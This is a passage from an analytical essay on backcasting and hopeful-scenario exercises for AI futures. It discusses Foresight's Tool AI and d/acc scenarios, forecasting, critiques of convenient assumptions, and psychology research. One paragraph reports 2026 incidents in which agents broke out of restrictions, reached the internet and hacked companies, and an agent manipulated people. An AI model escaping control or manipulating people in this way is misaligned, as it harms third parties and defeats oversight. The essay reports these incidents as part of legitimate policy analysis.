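The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) is a version of the exercise that relies more on experts. Linda Petrini and Erkers wrote two scenarios for AI up to 2035, interviewing researchers, technologists and institutional decision-makers and revising the reports over several rounds of feedback. Foresight names 13 contributors to each scenario and says that none of them necessarily endorses the result. Contributors to the Tool AI scenario include the economist Anton Korinek, Anthony Aguirre of the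 Future of Life Institute and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author. Vitalik Buterin of the Ethereum blockchain and Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research contributed to the other.

Tool AI means powerful AI with limited agency that stays under human direction. The idea is that people could get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it. For example, a tool might propose a thousand molecules for a chemist to choose among, whereas an agent might run the whole research project. One milestone in the scenario is the creation of "capital dividend funds", which own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay the returns to citizens. That way people whose wages fall can still have an income.

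Petrini and Erkers do not expect this to end poverty. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post was more hopeful and thought demand for physical work would lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots could do nearly all of it. How long robots would take to reach that point matters a great deal but is unknown.

Tool AI depends mainly on developers accepting limits on what they build. A company that can earn more from an autonomous agent has little reason to stop at a tool, unless the law makes it pay for the harm its agents do or bans such agents. Foresight recorded a podcast in which Aguirre tested the scenario on these questions of incentives and liability. The limits also slow work down, because a person who checks each important step will often be the slowest part of the process.

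The second scenario is about d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration). Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, which many separate groups would build. In the scenario's energy section, communities install solar panels and batteries in small local grids. They stay connected to the main grid and make money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. When the main grid fails, they disconnect and use their own electricity. Falling equipment costs and this new income make the system possible without relying on idealism.

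The commenter on the launch post, who had researched small nuclear reactors, liked the plan to earn money from the grid but doubted several details. They said that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, and that farms in shipping containers are inefficient if they rely on artificial light. They also thought most scientists would rather specialise than divide their careers between universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and business, as they do in the scenario.

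The battery objection is the most serious. A battery that pays for itself by storing midday sunshine for the evening needs to hold only a few hours of power, so a town that wants to survive a three-day failure has to pay for the extra storage itself. Petrini and Erkers recognise that rich communities can afford several days of backup and poor ones cannot, which they call "resilience inequality".

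Erkers discusses combining the two paths in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Tool AI works only if every capable developer stays within the limits, which is easier to enforce with few developers and a central authority. The two paths are awkward to combine because d/acc would involve many developers and less central authority. But d/acc would also give people better defences, such as secure software and fast vaccines, for when somebody breaks the limits.

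### Turning milestones into forecasts

A milestone such as "capital dividend funds spread" is too vague to check. Foresight therefore worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about milestones in both scenarios. Each question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. One about the dividend funds could be "Before 2030, will any national government pay all adult citizens a yearly dividend from a fund that owns shares in AI companies?" Without the word "national", Alaska might already count, because the state pays residents a dividend from an investment fund built with oil money.

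People then submit probabilities, and Metaculus combines them into a median that accounts for when each person forecast. Foresight also offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on its questions. That competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030.

Planners can use forecasts to see which parts of a scenario need more work. For example, if forecasters gave the dividend question only a 5 percent chance, a planner whose scenario relies on such funds to replace lost wages would have to explain what could raise the odds or find another source of income.

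Such forecasts don't cover whether reaching a milestone would do any good. An earlier workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, also called AI Pathways, came closer to answering that question. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030 and used forecasts from professional forecasters and subject experts to look for the actions that would do most to bring about a good one.

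### Can AI remain a tool until 2035?

In Foresight's course and its Tool AI scenario, AI is still a tool in 2035, whereas entrants in the 2022 contest had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years and explain how it had gone well. Course participants can therefore leave out how anyone kept AGI safe. They ought to explain instead why nobody has built AGI when several rich companies are trying to, but the worksheet has no question about that.

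The premise already looks doubtful in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the anniversary of the book with the same title, traces the rise of AI agents to 2025, when programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to complete software tasks that take hours. These agents alone don't necessarily rule out Tool AI, because a programmer who gives an agent a task and checks the result is still in charge, though "limited agency" now understates what the agent can do.

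The incidents of the following summer are harder to reconcile with it. In a post, Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated people. The post is hardly neutral, since their book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but it links to reports on the incidents from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody was meaningfully directing those agents. People who want a Tool AI future now have to restrain systems that already exist, which is harder than not building them.

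As Petrini and Erkers present it, Tool AI is attractive mainly because it might deliver major benefits without the risks of developing AGI. They report that nearly every expert they interviewed for the project preferred it, at least for the near term. The commenter on the launch post found this surprising, because only one of 39 voters in an Effective Altruism Forum survey had favoured banning AI agents. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. As she understood their answers, they liked it because people could still develop AGI later, once they had learned to live with the tools and had built institutions to handle stronger AI.

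This is a good argument for wanting the path. A society that waits can still build AGI in 2040, but one that builds it in 2028 may not be able to undo the decision. Waiting has drawbacks, including for patients whom an earlier AGI might have cured. The experts' agreement is weaker support, since Petrini and Erkers picked the small group for this project. Neither the argument nor the agreement shows that governments and companies can be persuaded to wait.

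People could still choose this path. Even the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 makes an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. But working backward from a 2035 in which AI is still a tool shows that the limits must be in force before anyone builds AGI. If AGI could be built in 2027 or 2028, governments have to agree on the limits almost immediately, but the first milestone on the course worksheet is in 2030.

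## Do these exercises lead to better strategy?

The Tool AI example suggests that working backward can reveal an urgent deadline. Supporters of hopeful visions expect much more from them than that.

### What a hopeful vision could add

elteerkers and Skoglund argue that people who want to shape the long-term future should pay more attention to what they call very positive futures. Humanity could survive and still end up with a future far worse than the best one available, so people need some idea of what to aim for. Otherwise they might even make a mediocre future permanent. For example, a group that worries only about extinction might support building today's values into a powerful AI forever, which would prevent any later moral progress.

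A target can also change how people rank their options. If two causes reduce existential risk equally, elteerkers and Skoglund would favour the one that also makes a very good future more likely. That might be a reason to choose AI safety over nuclear security, because safe AI could do much more good than nuclear technology. A positive goal may also suggest different policies. Someone who wants to stop a few firms from gaining too much power through AI will probably think of things to ban, while someone who wants everybody to have access to powerful AI might think of public data centres.

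The last argument is about recruitment and motivation. Many early thinkers about existential risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome human limits. Here elteerkers and Skoglund quote Sandberg's view that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". They also hope to reach technology enthusiasts who dislike talk of risk, though they admit this could make people keener on unchecked development.

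These are reasonable guesses from people who state their bias: elteerkers works for Foresight, and Skoglund is her partner. Skoglund still thinks most people working on the long-term future should focus on existential risk.

### Good endings from easy assumptions

kokotajlod's worry about background variables is more damaging than the complaints about the contest's rules, because it applies to any exercise that requires a happy ending. (The username belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project.) In the comments on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, he pointed out that writers who need a good ending will tend to give these variables convenient values, such as a slow takeoff, easy alignment and a small disaster that warns people in time. He didn't mind optimistic stories as such. But if people use the stories as targets, they will fail, because the real world won't have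 those values.

His analogy was Covid-19. If a government had asked in January 2020 for stories in which few people die and the economy hardly suffers, writers would have imagined a virus that spreads slowly and rarely kills, masks and vaccines that work unusually well, and a public that obeys every lockdown. A government that planned from these stories might have ordered a lockdown strict enough to do economic and psychological damage but too weak to control the virus.

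kokotajlod's remedy was to tell entrants to start with a realistic world and then describe actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions can be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for something difficult, but assuming a convenient takeoff is cheating. He also wanted judges to mark such entries harshly, and thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from them. An organiser agreed that it was more useful to study success that came from "agency rather than luck" and said the institute would consider adjusting the rules.

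After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the discussion and reported that many entries were surprisingly gloomy about giant corporations and the climate. They were mostly not gloomy about alignment, which many entrants did not seem to realise was difficult. This is one finalist's impression, but it is what kokotajlod had predicted. Wagner admitted to making the spread of prediction markets look effortless in "Peace Through Prophecy". That is a milder fault, because people can at least work to spread prediction markets.

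An example with invented numbers shows how an easy assumption can lead to the wrong plan. Under plan A, companies build AGI quickly and rely on ordinary safety tests. Under plan B, governments slow everyone down for years to allow more safety research. Plan B costs a lot and can fail for political reasons.

| | Success if alignment is easy (30% likely) | Success if alignment is hard (70% likely) | Overall chance of success |
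|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Plan B | 55% | 25% | 34% |

Plan A's overall score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 = 27.5. Plan B is better overall, but a story set in the easy world makes plan A look better by 25 points. Plan A is better overall only if the chance that alignment is easy is above about 44 percent.

Setting each background variable to its most probable value helps, but it can mislead. If alignment had a 48 percent chance of being easy, a realistic story would still be set in the world where alignment is hard and plan B does better, although plan A would be slightly better overall (41 percent against 39). Planners should therefore test each plan in both worlds. They can ignore the hard world only if every available plan would fail there, which they would have to argue for.

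A reader who finds every year of a long timeline believable can still be much too confident about its ending. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working if the earlier ones did, the whole plan has only about a 35 percent chance of success. If planners find a backup for each step that works half the time when the first choice fails, each step's chance rises to 95 percent and the whole plan's to about 60 percent.

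### Honesty and utopian zeal

Czynski considered the contest's picture of a familiar-looking 2045 to be propaganda and said that promoting it to the public would be lying. Czynski saw a worse risk that the Future of Life Institute might come to believe the picture and choose its projects based on fiction.

The contest's defender replied that the alternatives were also immoral. If a truly good future would frighten people, its supporters could hide it, invent a nicer one, or describe it so alarmingly that everyone rejects it. The defender preferred to describe it as well as ordinary language allows, just as the number of stars in the sky conveys infinity better than the number of apples in a bucket. Czynski answered that a future can be good for the people living in it even if there is no honest way to make it sound appealing today.

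kokotajlod at first shared the worry about propaganda, but largely came round once the defender explained that the rules described a goal. This seems right as long as readers know that they are looking at a goal. Wagner's note of caution told them so, but such a label can easily get lost if a film uses the same world, and the institute was considering working with film-makers.

The defender also saw a risk that the most plausible route to a good 2045 might be one the institute would not want to publish, such as a secret group inside an AI company controlling AGI. Entrants would then write about governments cooperating instead, and readers would learn about a less likely route.

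The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom elteerkers and Skoglund quote, describes a different risk. At best, utopian thinking has a reputation for naive, top-down plans, like those behind badly designed cities and failed communes. At worst, people who believe they are building paradise become willing to crush anyone who gets in the way. This is especially worrying with AI, since a group that controlled AGI might be able to force its paradise on everyone.

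The best reply is to keep several visions and let people revise them. The Future of Life Institute's contest did this fairly well. Its finalists disagreed about who should control AI, and an organiser described the contest as the first step in a program that would try other sets of rules.

### What happened after earlier backcasting projects

Keeping several visions may have a drawback, according to the best long-term evidence on backcasting. Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers on the method from 1973 to 2022, but only a few efforts to compare projects systematically. One of these, Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), used interviews and documents to assess the results of three Dutch projects after five to ten years.

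- **Meat alternatives (1993–1997).** This project led to a research programme and to product development by several companies. One of them, Campina, successfully launched a meat alternative.
- **Shared use of farmland (1993–1997).** Participants wanted to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management. Planners later included some of these ideas in regional plans around the town of Winterswijk.
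- **Household food (1998–2000).** Very little happened afterwards.

Even the two successful projects had produced only niche activities, and public money paid for most of them. The Ministry of Agriculture stopped supporting the work on meat alternatives, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

The two successful projects each developed a single vision and had enthusiastic champions, protection from senior people, and participants who contributed money or extra work. The household project had three visions and none of this support. With only three cases, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Quist had worked on both the meat and household projects, and had no comparison group. Vegetarian food was gaining market share anyway, so some of the new products might have appeared without any backcasting.

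If a single vision does produce more action, organisers have to weigh that against the risk that it makes people zealous. Quist found a possible compromise in the two successful projects, where the core of the vision stayed the same while participants adapted the rest. Follow-up is a limited measure of whether a strategy is good, because people can spend years carrying out a bad plan.

### Does imagining a good future make people act?

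Psychologists have tested the claim about motivation more directly. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguish expectations from fantasies. Someone with a positive expectation thinks a good outcome is likely, while someone with a positive fantasy enjoys imagining it, however likely it is.

In the first of their four studies, 83 male students in Munich rated their chances of finding a suitable job and said how often they had positive and negative fantasies about starting work. Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of them. Those with high expectations had received more job offers and earned more, while those with more positive fantasies had received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications. The other studies, on romance, exams and recovery from hip surgery, found a similar contrast.

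These studies were correlational, so something else could explain both the fantasies and the poor results. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) therefore ran four experiments, reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*. In the first, 164 female students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. About half then continued the fantasy, while the others questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. The researchers measured systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people get ready for effort. It fell by about 1.7 mmHg in the fantasy group and rose by 0.2 in the other. The effect was small, explaining about 2.4 percent of the variation. Positive fantasies also lowered energy in the other three experiments, including one in which 50 students imagined doing well or badly in an essay contest.

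Findings about high heels may not apply to AI policy, and neither project tested people who had to plan a route to the future they imagined. The closest match to such planning is mental contrasting, in which people imagine a good future and then think about what currently stands in its way. Four experiments in *Self-regulation of goal setting* (2001) found that it made people strongly committed to goals they expected to reach and weakly committed to goals they did not. People who only fantasised were moderately committed whether or not they expected to reach the goal.

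Mental contrasting would be useful for strategy, since it helps people give up hopeless goals as well as pursue realistic ones. But it depends on accurate expectations. Someone who has read twenty stories in which alignment is easy may expect too much, and mental contrasting could then make them more committed to plan A.

Utopias for whole societies may also motivate people. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies. In the first, people who engaged in more utopian thinking were more inclined to seek change and criticise their society, but also to use utopias as an escape. In the second, thinking about an ideal society increased people's intentions to criticise and change their own, though intentions are weaker evidence than actions. The third suggested that this increase happens because people compare the ideal with society as it is, which is again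 mental contrasting.

The kind of utopia probably matters too. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared green and science-fiction utopias and found that people associated the green one with warmth and other good qualities. Results about ideal societies in general may therefore not apply to a future full of AI.

### Experiments with AI backcasting

In the summer of 2022, a panel of AI experts in Hungary held two one-day backcasting workshops. They agreed on a vision, set goals for 2060 and then chose steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. This order is closer to real backcasting than Foresight's worksheet, which starts with the earliest date. In their vision, AI serves human well-being and stays within ecological limits, companies care less about profit, and communities share control.

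The panel made continued human oversight a precondition of this future, although they expected AI to be fully capable of developing itself. Whether people can oversee such AI is one of the hardest questions, and the panel assumed that they can. All but one of the participants were men, and nobody mentioned European regulation, even though the EU was already working on its AI Act. The organisers strongly recommend the method to policymakers, but without a comparison group they could not show that it produced better ideas than an ordinary discussion.

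RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop in Washington in June 2024 that used history to make backcasting more realistic. Twelve people from business, government and technology considered two good versions of 2045. One was an adaptation of "Rising Choir" from Foresight's worldbuilding challenge, and RAND wrote the other, which was less decentralised. The participants also studied three historical cases: machines that replaced workers, the effects of electricity on productivity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century.

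The participants discussed monopolies in AI, international cooperation and more flexible regulation, all already familiar topics in AI policy. The organisers thought history had stretched people's imagination and kept the discussion realistic. But they called the workshop a pilot and recommended designing future ones to measure whether history helps.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives similar groups the same problem and has some of them backcast while others simply discuss it. Judges who didn't know which method each group had used could then compare the plans. They could count the missing steps, such as the buyer that Grace forgot, even though they couldn't know which plan for AGI would work.

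### Did the contest achieve its own aims?

The Future of Life Institute hoped its worldbuilding contest would lead to more positive thinking, policy ideas, new collaborators and better messages. The contest clearly got its entrants to think hard about a good future, though they may have been unusually hopeful to begin with.

The evidence on policy comes from before the contest. When it announced the contest, the Future of Life Institute said that several of its policy initiatives at the time had begun at the 2019 worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit. It didn't name them or explain how worldbuilding had helped. The participants might well have come up with the same ideas if they had spent those days discussing AI at an ordinary conference.

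One commenter asked the institute to write a retrospective after the contest, but it does not seem to have published one. The podcast and the scriptwriting contest suggest that it still believed in hopeful stories, while the bad futures in *Tomorrow's AI* suggest that it did not want to rely on them alone. None of these projects shows that an entry changed a policy or that the institute found lasting collaborators through the contest.

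### Testing a plan against other futures

Exploratory scenarios openly vary the background variables. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates. Each begins by listing its assumptions, and policymakers are meant to check how their policies would do in all five. Kokotajlo was one of the project's advisers.

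A government policy of supporting open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, works well in one ending of the scenario called "Plateau" and badly in the other. In the first, a huge training run brings only modest gains, and open models keep AI cheap and widely available. In the second, the training run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and hackers use versions without safeguards for a wave of cyberattacks. A government that wants to support open models might therefore improve its cyber defences first, which would help in both endings.

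Such scenarios do not give people a goal, and they can become outdated quickly. "Plateau" has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, which has not happened. But a hopeful plan that works only in "Plateau" needs more work.

Role-play tests whether people would do what a plan requires of them. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviews many ways to study the future of AI and concludes that realistic role-play deserves more attention. This conclusion led to the game Intelligence Rising. Players could test the Delhi Accords from "Peace Through Prophecy", for instance, with one team acting as the United States and another as China. If the team ahead in AI keeps refusing to merge its laboratories with the other's, the plan needs a stronger reason for that team to agree.

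Avin notes that a game's results depend heavily on the players' expertise and the facilitator's skill. The designers also have to decide how fast AI improves during the game, so they can make things too easy, just as a writer can.

Planners can also combine these methods. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes how this was done for Europe's fresh waters. A group working on AI could choose one goal, such as international inspection of large training runs, and work backward from it twice, once assuming slow progress and once assuming that AI rapidly improves itself. If both plans require trained inspectors, the group can start training them now. If rapid self-improvement leaves no time to negotiate a treaty, the group needs another way to get inspectors into the data centres.
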